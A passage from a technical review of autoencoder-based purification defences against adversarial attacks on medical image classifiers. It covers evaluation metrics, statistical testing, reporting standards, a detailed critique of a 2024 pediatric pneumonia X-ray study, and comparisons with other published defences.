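The recovery fraction is (78 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 83%, but the classifier now misses 40 diseased patients, compared with 10 before the attack. Sensitivity has recovered by only 57%, while specificity is higher than before the attack. A purifier that erases faint findings could produce this pattern, because it makes sick patients look healthy.

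The problem gets worse when the disease is rare. In a screening programme with 100 diseased and 9,900 healthy patients, the same sensitivity and specificity give an accuracy of 95.6% after purification, compared with 90% on clean images. The recovery fraction is 108%, but the classifier misses 30 more diseased patients than it did before the attack.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier reports disease. Lowering the threshold finds more diseased patients but causes more false alarms. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, does not depend on a threshold. This makes it useful for comparing models, but it can miss a problem that purification causes. If rebuilding the images lowers every patient's score by 0.2, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same,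 but at a threshold of 0.5 every patient who used to score between 0.5 and 0.7 now gets a negative result.

A new threshold might correct such a shift. Researchers should choose it using images outside the test set, and they must apply the same threshold to attacked and unattacked images, because a clinic does not know which are which.

Calibration describes how closely the predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease. When a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 patients an 80% probability of disease, about 80 of them have it. If only 55 of every 100 patients given that probability after purification have the disease, the classifier has become overconfident. The AUROC may not change, but the probability would mislead a doctor who uses it to decide on a biopsy.

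Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025, lists AUROC, sensitivity and specificity as examples of suitable measures. It also recommends reporting results at different thresholds and for important subgroups, such as those defined by disease severity or imaging equipment. Subgroup results are especially relevant to purifiers because they may preserve large tumours but erase early ones.

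All these measures require a reference standard, which the FDA defines as the best available representation of each patient's true condition. If doctors established it by reading the images, the FDA asks how many took part, what their qualifications were and how much they disagreed. The FDA also says that test images should generally come from different hospitals than the development images. For a purifier, the images used to train the autoencoder should count as development images.

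### Attack success rate

Many studies report an attack success rate, the share of images on which the attack achieves its goal. This differs from the drop in accuracy. Carlini and colleagues note that some authors count only images that the classifier originally got right, while others count any image whose classification changes.

In the example with 200 patients, the classifier was right about 180 of them before the attack and 40 after it. Suppose the attack made 150 correct answers wrong and, by accident, 10 wrong answers correct. The attack's success rate is 150 out of 180 (83%) if only originally correct answers count, and 160 out of 200 (80%) if every change counts, while accuracy fell by 70 percentage points.

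With a purifier, the attack success rate can also leave out errors caused by reconstruction. After purification, Li and colleagues' classifier was right about 63.5% of unattacked images and 62.8% of attacked ones. If the rate were calculated only on images whose unattacked versions were classified correctly after purification, it could be as low as 1%, even though the classifier was wrong about 37% of the attacked images.

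The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. A fraudulent provider who wants to bill for treatment needs healthy patients to look sick, while someone hiding a disease needs a sick patient to look healthy. In the 200-patient example, 4% of healthy patients and 40% of diseased patients still get the wrong diagnosis after purification, so the defence works much better against the provider.

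When a study uses several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of images, and never on the same image, together they defeat the defence on 60% of images, although separate results would show 30% for each.

### Why a similar image is not enough

Researchers often measure how closely the rebuilt image x̂ resembles the original x. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is a rescaled form of the mean squared error:

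PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(max² / MSE)

Here max is the highest pixel value, and a higher PSNR means a smaller error. PSNR therefore gives small findings just as little weight. Erasing the earlier example's 6-pixel-wide nodule from a 224 by 224 X-ray gives a PSNR of 51 decibels, and leaving a perturbation of 2/255 in place gives 42, both of which would normally count as very good.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images:

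SSIM = (2μₓμₓ̂ + c₁)(2σₓₓ̂ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μₓ̂² + c₁)(σₓ² + σₓ̂² + c₂))

In each window, μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance and σₓₓ̂ the covariance, which measures whether the two images get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The final SSIM is the average over all windows. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, only 144 of the X-ray's 47,524 windows touch the nodule. If SSIM fell from 1 to 0 in all 144, the average would still be 0.997.

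Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the images inside a network that has already learned to recognise everyday photographs:

LPIPS = Σₗ wₗ · ‖Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(x̂)‖²

Fₗ is the network's output at layer l, and wₗ is the weight of that layer. LPIPS is a distance, so lower is better and identical images score 0. According to *M3-Score* (2026), it matches human judgement of natural images better than PSNR or SSIM does, but it inherits the bias of a network trained on ImageNet. That training does not require the network to recognise diagnostic features such as microcalcifications.

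*M3-Score* also cites real MRI, CT and X-ray cases in which PSNR and SSIM missed local structural errors, and evidence that both measures underestimate blurring. Autoencoders often blur images, so these measures are weakest at detecting the fault that most needs checking in a purifier.

Similarity between the original and rebuilt images is weak evidence that the diagnosis will stay the same. With Bertrand and Cardei's rebuilt mammograms, the classifier changed its diagnosis for about one lesion in nine even when the images were almost identical. Some researchers still treat similarity as a sign of diagnostic value. *Physiology-Informed Generative Multi-Task Network for Contrast-Free CT Perfusion* (2025) suggests that a higher similarity score could mean comparable diagnoses when clinicians assess the images, although the study also had experts inspect them.

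*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends task-based assessment for this reason. If a scan is meant to find lesions, an image that has lost the lesion fails, however good it looks. Similarity scores can help developers find the cause of a failure, but only testing the diagnoses made from the images can show that they are still correct.

### How many patients a study needs

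In the 200-patient example, sensitivity after purification was 60%, but another 100 diseased patients would probably give a somewhat different figure. For a proportion p measured on n patients, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 60 out of 100, this gives 50% to 70%. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where a variant called the Wilson interval works better. For the 96 out of 100 healthy patients, the Wilson interval runs from 90% to 98%. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within two points, a study needs about 865 diseased patients. Healthy patients do not count toward this number, so a large test set can still be too small if it contains few cases of the disease.

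These formulas assume that patients are independent. Ten images from one patient provide less information than one image from each of ten patients. The interval also leaves out differences between training runs, so researchers should train the purifier more than once. They can estimate an interval for the recovery fraction by bootstrapping: repeatedly drawing patients from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the fraction each time.

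Researchers should compare results with and without the purifier on the same patients and analyse them in pairs. Suppose a classifier identifies 900 of 1,000 diseased patients without the purifier and 885 with it. If these were two separate groups, the loss would be 1.5 points with a margin of error of 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance. But if they are the same patients, the purifier might have turned 20 correct answers wrong and 5 wrong answers correct. McNemar's test uses only these 25 changes. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000, and the interval for the loss narrows to between 0.5 and 2.5 points.

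The pairs also show how many patients' diagnoses the purifier changes. If it had turned 95 correct answers wrong and 80 wrong answers correct, sensitivity would have fallen by the same 1.5 points, but 175 patients would have received a different diagnosis.

### When "clinical accuracy recovered" is justified

A study may find no statistically significant loss of accuracy simply because it is small. Suppose 45 of 50 diseased patients are diagnosed correctly from clean images and 44 after attack and purification, because three patients lose a correct diagnosis and two gain one. The difference is far from significant, but the confidence interval runs from a gain of 7 percentage points to a loss of 11, so the classifier could now be missing one more diseased patient in every nine or ten.

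A non-inferiority test deals with this by requiring evidence that any loss is small. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, the largest loss doctors would accept for that disease. They can claim recovery only if the entire confidence interval for the loss lies below the margin. With a margin of five points, the study of 50 patients fails. The study of 1,000 would pass if it had compared purified attacked images with clean ones and found the same 20 losses and 5 gains. The loss would be statistically significant, but its confidence interval would end at 2.5 points.

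Accuracy after purification should be compared with the original classifier's accuracy on clean images, since that is the performance the hospital had before the attack. Sensitivity and specificity each need a separate margin for acceptable loss, because a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. Unattacked images should also be purified and tested the same way.

The margin largely determines how many patients the study needs. Suppose purification changes the answer for one diseased patient in ten but has no overall effect on sensitivity. For an 80% chance of passing, the study would need about 310 diseased patients with a margin of five percentage points and about 1,960 with a margin of two.

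### What radiologists can add

In a reader study, several radiologists diagnose the same patients from original and rebuilt images without knowing which they are seeing. The order should be random, with several weeks between two readings of the same patient so that the radiologists don't remember the case. A study needs several readers because radiologists differ in skill and in how readily they report disease.

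Having readers examine the purified images can reveal findings that the purifier erased and that a weak classifier would have missed anyway. The readers should make a diagnosis rather than rate image quality, because quality ratings can mislead, as the study of deep vein clots showed.

If the radiologist sees the original image and only the classifier gets the purified one, a reader study should test the radiologist and classifier together. The radiologist may catch a nodule that the classifier missed, or may trust a wrong negative result and look less carefully. Researchers can also have doctors read the attacked images to check that the attack doesn't change their diagnosis, as an August 2026 study did with clinicians and X-rays.

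### What to report about the attack

A purified accuracy means little unless readers know what attack the purifier faced. A study should report at least:

- ε and the pixel scale it refers to, and whether the researchers rounded the attacked image to 8 or 12 bits before testing it.
- The step size, number of steps and number of random restarts. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that twice as many steps do not make the attack more successful, and note that at least 10 random starts have worked well.
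- What the attacker knew about the classifier and the purifier. Carlini and colleagues consider a defence-unaware attack the bare minimum, which "in no way suggests" that a defence will withstand others.
- Whether the attacker wanted any wrong answer or a particular one.
- Accuracy at several values of ε, up to one at which the defence fails completely.

Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on everyday photographs at ε = 8/255 generally need up to 100 or 1,000 steps. Ma and colleagues needed only 20 to bring undefended medical classifiers to 0% accuracy, but attacks on a purified classifier may need more, because a purifier can make the gradient harder to follow. PGD should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM at the same ε. If it doesn't, the researchers have probably set it up badly.

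The last item on the list is a check on the attack. An attacker with a larger ε can use every smaller perturbation too, so a properly run attack should succeed more often as ε grows. At ε = 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Yet Waghela and colleagues reported 71.75% accuracy after purification at ε = 0.9 on images of ten kinds of clothing, where guessing would score 10%. The attack was therefore far weaker than its ε allowed, so the result cannot show that the defence was strong.

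*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that a system that uses random noise will eventually fail even on a clean image if researchers test it often enough. If it is right 95% of the time on an image, it has about a 60% chance of being right ten times in a row. Counting an image as lost after one failure in ten restarts would therefore exaggerate the attack's success. Researchers should run each final attacked image through such a purifier several times and report how often the diagnosis is right.

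### What regulators ask for

The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the EU AI Act's rules on accuracy and security as they stood before amendments in July 2026. Developers of high-risk systems must state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect against adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack. The amendments delay the high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These products include medical technologies, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*. In the United States, the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) treats cybersecurity as part of device safety, but its recommendations are not binding. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, still a draft in October 2026, recommends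 confidence intervals for all performance estimates. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that month that the agency planned to finalise it within 12 months.

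## What did the 2024 chest X-ray pneumonia study show?

*Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* (Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq, 2024) reports an early direct test of autoencoder purification on medical images. The researchers attacked classifiers that diagnose pneumonia from children's chest X-rays, passed the attacked images through an autoencoder and reported that accuracy improved by up to 16%. Taken at face value, the published figures imply that the autoencoder restored at most about 30% of the accuracy lost to the attack. But some of those figures contradict each other, and it isn't clear that the experiment measured what it was meant to measure.

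### The experiment

The X-rays came from the routine care of children aged one to five at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. Each was labeled normal, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia. Ashraf and colleagues used 4,140 images for training, 1,034 for validation and 616 for testing, all 224 by 224 pixels.

The study tested three classifiers: the standard pretrained networks VGG16 and VGG19, and a "Stack Model" that combines the features of two smaller networks, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet169, to make one diagnosis. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 86% for VGG16, 84% for VGG19 and 82.6% for the Stack Model.

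The attacks were FGSM and PGD, each at ε = 0.001, 0.006, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4. The paper does not give the pixel scale for ε, PGD's step size or number of steps, or the network used to compute the attacks.

Ashraf and colleagues made 100 attacked test images per class for each attack and each ε, so each accuracy under attack was presumably measured on 300 images. They list 6,750 attacked images per attack, including those for training and validation, which is too few for a separate set per classifier. All three classifiers were therefore probably tested on the same images, which would make this a transfer attack on at least two of them. The attacks also appear not to have been designed to get past the autoencoder, since it was used only after the attacked images were made.

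### How much accuracy came back

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after purification.

| Classifier and attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.006 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, FGSM | 38 → 42 | 35 → 42 | 36 → 43 | 34 → 45 | 37 → 45 |
| VGG19, PGD | 36 → 45 | 38 → 43 | 34 → 49 | 31 → 46 | 31 → 47 |
| VGG16, FGSM | 31 → 41 | 35 → 41 | 35 → 43 | 33 → 46 | 31 → 44 |
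| VGG16, PGD | 31 → 46 | 35 → 46 | 33 → 45 | 37 → 44 | 30 → 46 |
| Stack Model, FGSM | 28 → 31 | 34 → 37 | 33 → 39 | 37 → 33 | 34 → 40 |
| Stack Model, PGD | 31 → 46 | 30 → 44 | 30 → 43 | 36 → 44 | 32 → 38 |

The highest purified accuracy was 49%, for VGG19 under PGD at ε = 0.05. The recovery fraction there is

(49 − 34) / (84 − 34) = 30%

With 300 images, the 95% confidence interval for that 49% runs from about 43% to 55%. Even the upper end is 29 percentage points below the classifier's clean accuracy.

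The 16% in the paper's abstract is a rise of 16 percentage points. Two models gained that much, VGG19 (31% to 47%) and VGG16 (30% to 46%), both under PGD at ε = 0.4. If ε is on a 0-to-1 scale, the attack would be plainly visible at that setting. Across all 30 combinations, average accuracy rose from 33.5% to 42.8%, a recovery fraction of about 18%. The average gain was 12 points against PGD and 7 against FGSM.

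In one case, purification lowered accuracy, with the Stack Model under FGSM at ε = 0.1 falling from 37% to 33%. That difference is 12 images out of 300 and could easily be due to chance, but so could the gains of three or four points elsewhere in the table.

Ashraf and colleagues do not report sensitivity or specificity after purification, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors are missed pneumonias and how many are only confusions between viral and bacterial pneumonia.

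### An autoencoder trained to copy

The encoder applies 32 filters to the image and halves its height and width, then repeats both steps. This produces 32 maps of 56 by 56 values, or 100,352 numbers, for an image of 50,176 pixels. The code is twice as large as the image, the same ratio as in Li and colleagues' autoencoder for handwritten digits. The paper's text describes the code as a dense layer "with a small number of neurons", which would have forced heavy compression, but its list of layers doesn't include one.

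Li and colleagues compensated for the large code by training on attacked images. Ashraf and colleagues' training tables list the same 3,000 clean X-rays as both input and target, and their text agrees. They also made 3,750 attacked training images for each attack, but these do not appear in the autoencoder's training tables. If the tables are right, this was not a denoising autoencoder. It was trained to copy its input, and its code was large enough to hold a perfect copy, including any perturbation.

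In practice, the autoencoder reproduced images poorly. Its validation loss, a mean squared error, was 0.0173. The square root gives a typical pixel error of 0.13 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 34 grey levels, which is larger than four of the five values of ε. The loss corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 17.6 decibels, compared with 25.5 for DiffPure in Chen and Lu's experiments.

The autoencoder may have needed more training. It made 30 passes through 3,000 images in batches of 128, which is only about 720 weight updates.

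The pixel error does not by itself show that the diagnosis suffered, because it is a poor guide to classifier performance. Poor reconstruction might even explain some of the recovery, since distorting the whole image can also disrupt a perturbation. Ashraf and colleagues do not report accuracy on unattacked X-rays after purification, so any loss of accuracy from reconstruction itself is unknown.

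The study's results at ε = 0.001 allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy reconstruction alone removes. If ε is on a 0-to-1 scale, the attacked images differ from the clean ones by less than a hundredth of the autoencoder's typical error, so both should look almost the same after reconstruction. Average accuracy at this ε was 42% after purification, compared with 84% on clean images. Reconstruction would then lower accuracy by about 42 percentage points, and a hospital using this purifier would lose half of its classifier's accuracy even without an attack. This estimate assumes that the published accuracies are correct, which is doubtful for reasons unrelated to the autoencoder.

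### The 67% drop

According to the abstract, PGD reduced VGG16's accuracy by up to 67%. That figure is for ε = 0.05, where accuracy fell from 86% to 33%, a drop of 53 percentage points, or 62% in relative terms. The attack success rate printed beside that figure is also 67%, so someone probably copied the number into the wrong column.

The success rate is 100% minus the accuracy under attack, so it includes the 14% of X-rays that VGG16 got wrong without an attack.

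VGG16's largest real accuracy drop under PGD was 56 points, at ε = 0.4. Its largest drop under FGSM was 55 points, so PGD's apparent advantage on this network almost disappears. The corrected figure also weakens the paper's ranking of the classifiers by resilience. Under PGD, the largest drop was 53 points for VGG19 and 52.6 for the Stack Model, and the differences among the three classifiers come mostly from their clean accuracies.

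Ashraf and colleagues use these maximum figures to compare their work with seven earlier studies, and conclude that their defence outperforms the state of the art. The comparison mixes different diseases, attacks and starting accuracies. They also include only the black-box results from *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, although they report white-box gains of up to 74% for that study in their literature review. Another defence in the same comparison gained up to 45 points, nearly three times as much as theirs.

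### Accuracy that ignores the size of the attack

Averaging over the three classifiers and two attacks shows a more serious problem.

| ε | Average attacked accuracy | Average purified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 32.5% | 41.8% |
| 0.006 | 34.5% | 42.2% |
| 0.05 | 33.5% | 43.7% |
| 0.1 | 34.7% | 43.0% |
| 0.4 | 32.5% | 43.3% |

Accuracy under attack was the same at ε = 0.001 as at ε = 0.4, although the larger ε allows 400 times as much change to each pixel. It was also close to chance. Guessing among three equally common classes would average 33.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across tests of 300 images. The 30 accuracies under attack average 33.5%, also with a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

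Attacks do not usually produce this pattern. A successful attack makes the classifier wrong far more often than guessing would, as when Ma and colleagues' PGD attack reduced accuracy on chest X-rays to 0%. A weak attack leaves accuracy near its clean level. A transfer attack could by chance reduce one classifier to 33% at one ε, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if both attacks did so with three different networks at five very different strengths. If Ashraf and colleagues saved the images as ordinary 8-bit files, rounding should also have removed the smallest perturbation and left accuracy near 84%.

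Siddiqi, Ahraf and Kandhro (2023), two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, reported a more typical pattern in *Susceptibility of paediatric pneumonia detection model under projected gradient descent adversarial attacks*. Performance fell sharply as ε rose from 0.0001 to 0.009 and then stayed almost level, with a lowest accuracy of 33.33%. This makes a result near one third less surprising at a large ε. But the 2024 results show no such decline, even though the study's two smallest ε values, 0.001 and 0.006, lie within the range where the earlier model was still getting worse.

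Under attack, the classifiers must have spread their answers over several diagnoses. A classifier that gave every X-ray the same diagnosis would also score one third, but it would do so every time, and the reported accuracies range from 28% to 38%. Its precision, the share of the X-rays given a diagnosis that really have it, would average 0.11 over the three classes, because two of them would score zero. Ashraf and colleagues report precision between 0.27 and 0.39 under attack.

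### Two accuracies for the same clean images

The precision and recall table also has a row for clean images, which contradicts the clean accuracies given earlier in the paper. Ashraf and colleagues calculated recall, also called sensitivity, for each of the three classes, then averaged it with each class weighted by its number of images. This average always equals accuracy, as scikit-learn's documentation for *sklearn.metrics.recall_score* notes, because both are the number of correct answers across all classes divided by the total number of images.

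Their own figures confirm the rule. In all 30 attacked cases, recall and accuracy agree to the percentage point. Only the clean row differs:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Clean recall, as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 84% | 38% |
| VGG16 | 86% | 33% |
| Stack Model | 82.6% | 35% |

The two columns can't both be right if they describe the same images. The recall figures again look like the result of guessing. A classifier that assigned diagnoses to the 616 test X-rays at random, giving each diagnosis as often as it occurs, would be right about 35% of the time.

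### Mismatched labels as a possible cause

A simple programming mistake could produce all of these near-chance results. If a program classifies the images in a shuffled order but reads the correct diagnoses in their original order, it calculates accuracy by comparing predictions with other patients' diagnoses. Even a perfect classifier would then score near chance, whatever the size of the attack.

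This mistake is easy to make in Keras, a neural network library, because its function for loading images from folders shuffles them by default, according to the documentation for TensorFlow's *tf.keras.preprocessing.image.ImageDataGenerator*. The paper does not name its software, but the layer names listed for the Stack Model look like Keras output.

Keras users have run into the problem before. In *model.predict_generator not working with test images* (2018), rcam...@pwssc.org described a classifier for ten handwritten digits that scored 99.6% in the library's built-in evaluation. When he compared its predictions with the stored list of labels, it scored 10.3%, about what guessing would give. Another user put the labels in the same order as the images and got 99.2%. In *good model but bad confusion matrix* (2021), a model with more than 90% accuracy scored below 50% when its developer tabulated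 its predictions against the labels, until he or she turned shuffling off.

The first case closely resembles the contradiction in the pneumonia study. The built-in evaluation keeps each image with its label, so it could have given the correct clean accuracies of 82.6 to 86%. If precision and recall were calculated separately with the labels in the wrong order, they could have come out at 33 to 38% for the same classifiers.

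This diagnosis is an unproven inference from the published numbers, and Ashraf and colleagues do not discuss the pattern. Mismatched labels also do not explain the purified results. An average of 42.8% over 30 tests is too far above one third to be luck, so at least some of those predictions must have been compared with the right labels.

If the study used correct labels only for the purified results, 43% would be the classifiers' real accuracy on rebuilt images, and their real accuracy under attack would be unknown. At ε = 0.001, it might have been close to 84%. In that case, the autoencoder would have roughly halved the classifiers' accuracy while appearing to improve it.

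### What would settle the question

The quickest check is to run unattacked X-rays through the same program that scored the attacked ones. If VGG19 scores about 84%, the labels match and the near-chance results need another explanation. If it scores about 33%, the program is scoring images incorrectly and the accuracies for attacked images are invalid.

A list of each image's file name, correct diagnosis and predicted diagnosis would also be enough. Anyone could recalculate the accuracies from it without training or attacking a network again. Even a table of how often each true class received each diagnosis would help, because if the labels were mismatched, the three classes would receive nearly the same mix of diagnoses.

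Researchers would also need to classify unattacked X-rays after reconstruction to measure the effect of the autoencoder alone. If accuracy on these images is close to 42% with correctly matched labels, most of the remaining accuracy loss comes from the autoencoder, which would need better training before its effect on attacks was worth measuring.

As of October 2026, no correction, comment or replication appears to have been published, and the code, attacked images and individual predictions do not appear to have been released. The original X-rays are public, so another group could repeat the experiment, but it would have to choose its own values for the attack settings the study did not report.

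## What have other studies on medical images found?

Reported results range from nearly full recovery to a purifier that halved a classifier's accuracy. One study tested an autoencoder-like purifier in front of an unchanged classifier and reported accuracy on attacked and unattacked images, with and without the purifier. On chest X-rays, the purifier restored 56 to 67% of the accuracy lost to PGD attacks but lowered accuracy on unattacked images by 6 to 10 percentage points. Most of the higher figures come from studies that retrained the classifier, used a weak attack, or trained the defence on the attack they tested.

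### Purifiers from 2025 and 2026

To reduce the accuracy lost to denoising, Shim and Jo (2025), in *Siamese Denoising Autoencoders for Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Medical Image Analysis*, built a denoising autoencoder on a Siamese network, which consists of two copies of one network with identical weights. Each copy processes a different input, and the training loss compares their outputs. A simple loss of this kind for an autoencoder g, a clean image x and its noisy version x′ would be

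L = reconstruction error + λ · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

Every training pair includes the clean image, so the autoencoder has to learn to produce the same output with and without the noise. The second term, which compares the two outputs, would not protect the diagnosis on its own, because two equally blurred outputs also match. The reconstruction error has to keep both outputs close to the original.

Shim and Jo tested their autoencoder on chest X-rays, brain MRI, retinal photographs and skin images. They used six attacks, the widest range in any of these studies: FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's method, AutoAttack, DeepFool and SPSA. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the diagnosis, and SPSA estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs without needing its weights. Shim and Jo report higher accuracy with their autoencoder than with no defence or with other denoising defences.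 In the abstract, they give no accuracies or ε and do not state whether they designed the attacks to account for the autoencoder. This matters because even AutoAttack is a weak test of a purifier if it is run against the classifier alone.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks*, propose AdvPurify-GAN, which uses a GAN as the purifier. They report "favorable performance" under standard attacks compared with adversarial training and other purifiers, but their abstract gives no figures. They describe the work as the first use of adversarial purification in medical image analysis. This claim holds only if purification is defined narrowly, since researchers had put a denoiser in front of a COVID-19 classifier four years earlier. GANs also risk adding or removing tumours to make an image look typical, as Cohen and colleagues demonstrated.

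Alfarizy (2025) combined three defences in *Convolutional Block Attention Module dengan Mekanisme Selektif Denoising untuk Mengatasi Serangan Adversarial*, a master's thesis at Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia. A denoising autoencoder cleans the image, an attention module helps the classifier, a standard Xception network, focus on important features, and another block denoises the classifier's feature maps. The data were 5,863 chest X-rays and 3,662 retinal photographs. Under five attacks, the defended system scored 91.18 to 93.58% on the X-rays and 91.57 to 97.28% on the retinal photographs.

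The thesis's Indonesian and English abstracts differ on how much damage the attacks did. According to the Indonesian abstract, the attacks lowered accuracy on X-rays *to* between 0 and 62.66%, while according to the English one, they lowered it *by* that much. The Indonesian version is more plausible because PGD usually brings an undefended medical classifier close to 0%. If it is correct, the defence restored at least 91% of the accuracy lost to the most damaging attack, since clean accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

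Alfarizy nevertheless concludes that PGD is still a challenge, while the defence handled FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's method and the one-pixel attack well. This difference is plausible because DeepFool stops as soon as the diagnosis changes, so a slight disturbance can change it back, and a one-pixel attack leaves an isolated dot. PGD can change every pixel and push the image far beyond the point where the diagnosis changes. Alfarizy credits the autoencoder with much of the robustness, but the classifier changed too, so the results do not measure purification alone.

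Tsai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense for Medical Images*, tested an autoencoder only against one-pixel attacks, on skin, pathology, retinal-scan and chest images. They trained it on impulse noise, which closely resembles the attack because it replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. They warn that their results do not guarantee robustness to PGD or AutoAttack, which change many pixels at once.

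They also judged success by image quality, which is a particularly poor measure here. If an attacker changes one pixel of a 224 by 224 image from 0.3 to 1, the mean squared error is 0.7² / 50,176, or about 0.00001, so the attacked image has a PSNR of about 50 decibels before any defence. A purifier that removed the changed pixel but slightly blurred everything else would restore the diagnosis and still score lower than the attacked image.

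### A COVID-19 denoiser that failed on a second classifier

In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier* (2022), Kansal, Krishna and colleagues applied HGD, Liao and colleagues' denoiser, to chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. They trained a VGG-19 classifier, used it to compute FGSM and PGD perturbations, and trained the denoiser on the attacked images. For each image they chose ε at random between 0.8 and 8. They do not state the units, but grey levels are the only plausible ones, so the range is 0.003 to 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale.

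They then used the same attacked images and denoisers with both the VGG-19 classifier and COVID-Net, a published classifier that had played no part in training the denoisers.

| | VGG-19 | COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no purifier | 91% | 87% |
| FGSM, no purifier | 8% | 64% |
| PGD, no purifier | 8% | 67% |
| Attacked, purifier trained on pixel loss | 8% | 64% |
| Attacked, purifier trained on logit loss | 82% | 33% |
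| Attacked, purifier trained on both | 76% | 38% |

The purifier trained on pixel loss had no measurable effect, much like Liao and colleagues' U-Net on photographs. The purifier trained on logit loss had a recovery fraction of 89% for VGG-19 and −135% for COVID-Net, where purification lowered accuracy by more than the attack had.

Kansal and colleagues call the VGG-19 test white-box and the COVID-Net test black-box. By "white-box" they mean that they trained the purifier using the classifier it protects. Neither test used an attack designed to counter the purifier.

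After purification with the logit loss, COVID-Net apparently labeled almost every sick patient's X-ray as normal. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity for one diagnosis and is at best 1, was 0.50 for normal X-rays and 0.00 for both pneumonia and COVID-19. A classifier that labeled every X-ray normal would get exactly these scores, and 33% accuracy, on a test with equal numbers of each diagnosis.

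The defence did worse against the weaker attack partly because a weak attack leaves more correct answers to lose. If a purifier always gave 50% accuracy, it would gain 42 points for VGG-19 and lose 14 for COVID-Net. But accuracy after purification was far lower for COVID-Net, so the purifier must also have harmed the images in a way that affected VGG-19 less.

The logit loss makes this possible because it does not penalize changes that leave VGG-19's scores the same. Kansal and colleagues found that the resulting images looked clearly different from the originals, and concluded that the purifier had become highly dependent on VGG-19. They did not report accuracy on unattacked X-rays after purification. If their explanation is correct, COVID-Net would also misclassify many of those.

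This failure is not inevitable. On photographs, Liao and colleagues' purifier protected a second network almost as well as a purifier trained for that network. *Combatting Adversarial Attacks through Denoising and Dimensionality Reduction* (2018) reports an intermediate result for a denoising autoencoder outside medicine, which raised average accuracy from 13.76% to 95.55% in a semi-white-box setting but only from 18.54% to 78.37% in a black-box one. A hospital that buys a purifier should therefore test it with its own classifier, starting with unattacked images.

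### Reusing the encoder in the classifier

Abd El-Aziz, El-Khoribi and Khalifa (2024), in *RDMAA*, used an autoencoder to initialize a classifier rather than to purify its input. They trained the autoencoder to reconstruct images from clean and attacked versions, then copied the encoder's weights into the first six layers of a new classifier. The remaining layers started from random weights. After training, the classifier reads the original image directly, so no detail is lost in reconstruction.

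They tested this on lung nodules, leukaemia cells under the microscope and brain tumours in MRI, using small images of 52 or 64 pixels a side. They describe the lung images as X-rays, but the images come from LUNA16, a collection of CT scans. The attacks used ε = 0.005, which is just over one grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1, and PGD took only three steps.

| Images and attack | Clean | Attacked | RDMAA | Adversarial training |
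|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, FGSM | 90% | 35% | 88% | 86% |
| Lung, PGD | 90% | 40% | 83% | 80% |
| Leukaemia, FGSM | 86% | 66% | 89% | 78% |
| Leukaemia, PGD | 86% | 47% | 87% | 68% |
| Brain, FGSM | 95% | 70% | 93% | 86% |
| Brain, PGD | 95% | 77% | 93% | 78% |

(For leukaemia under PGD, they also give an attacked accuracy of 36%, but the 40-point gain they report fits only 47%.)

The recovery fractions range from 86% to 115%. They can exceed 100% because the new classifier also scored one to four points higher on unattacked images.

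Abd El-Aziz and colleagues appear to have computed the attacks on the original classifiers and tested the new classifiers on the same attacked images. If so, the new classifiers faced only a transfer attack, and their new weights alone may have given them some protection. To separate that protection from the autoencoder's effect, the researchers would need to train another classifier without the autoencoder and test it on the same images.

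The leukaemia images also come from only 89 patients, and the researchers divided the images at random. Pictures of the same patient's cells probably ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make every accuracy in those rows higher than it would be for new patients.

### Voting over noisy copies

Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *MedRDF*, protect an unchanged classifier by asking it the same question many times:

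1. The system makes 10,000 copies of the image and turns random pixels in each one black or white.
2. A median filter replaces every pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes most of this noise.
3. The classifier diagnoses each copy, and the most frequent diagnosis wins. If its lead over the runner-up could be due to chance, the system gives no answer.

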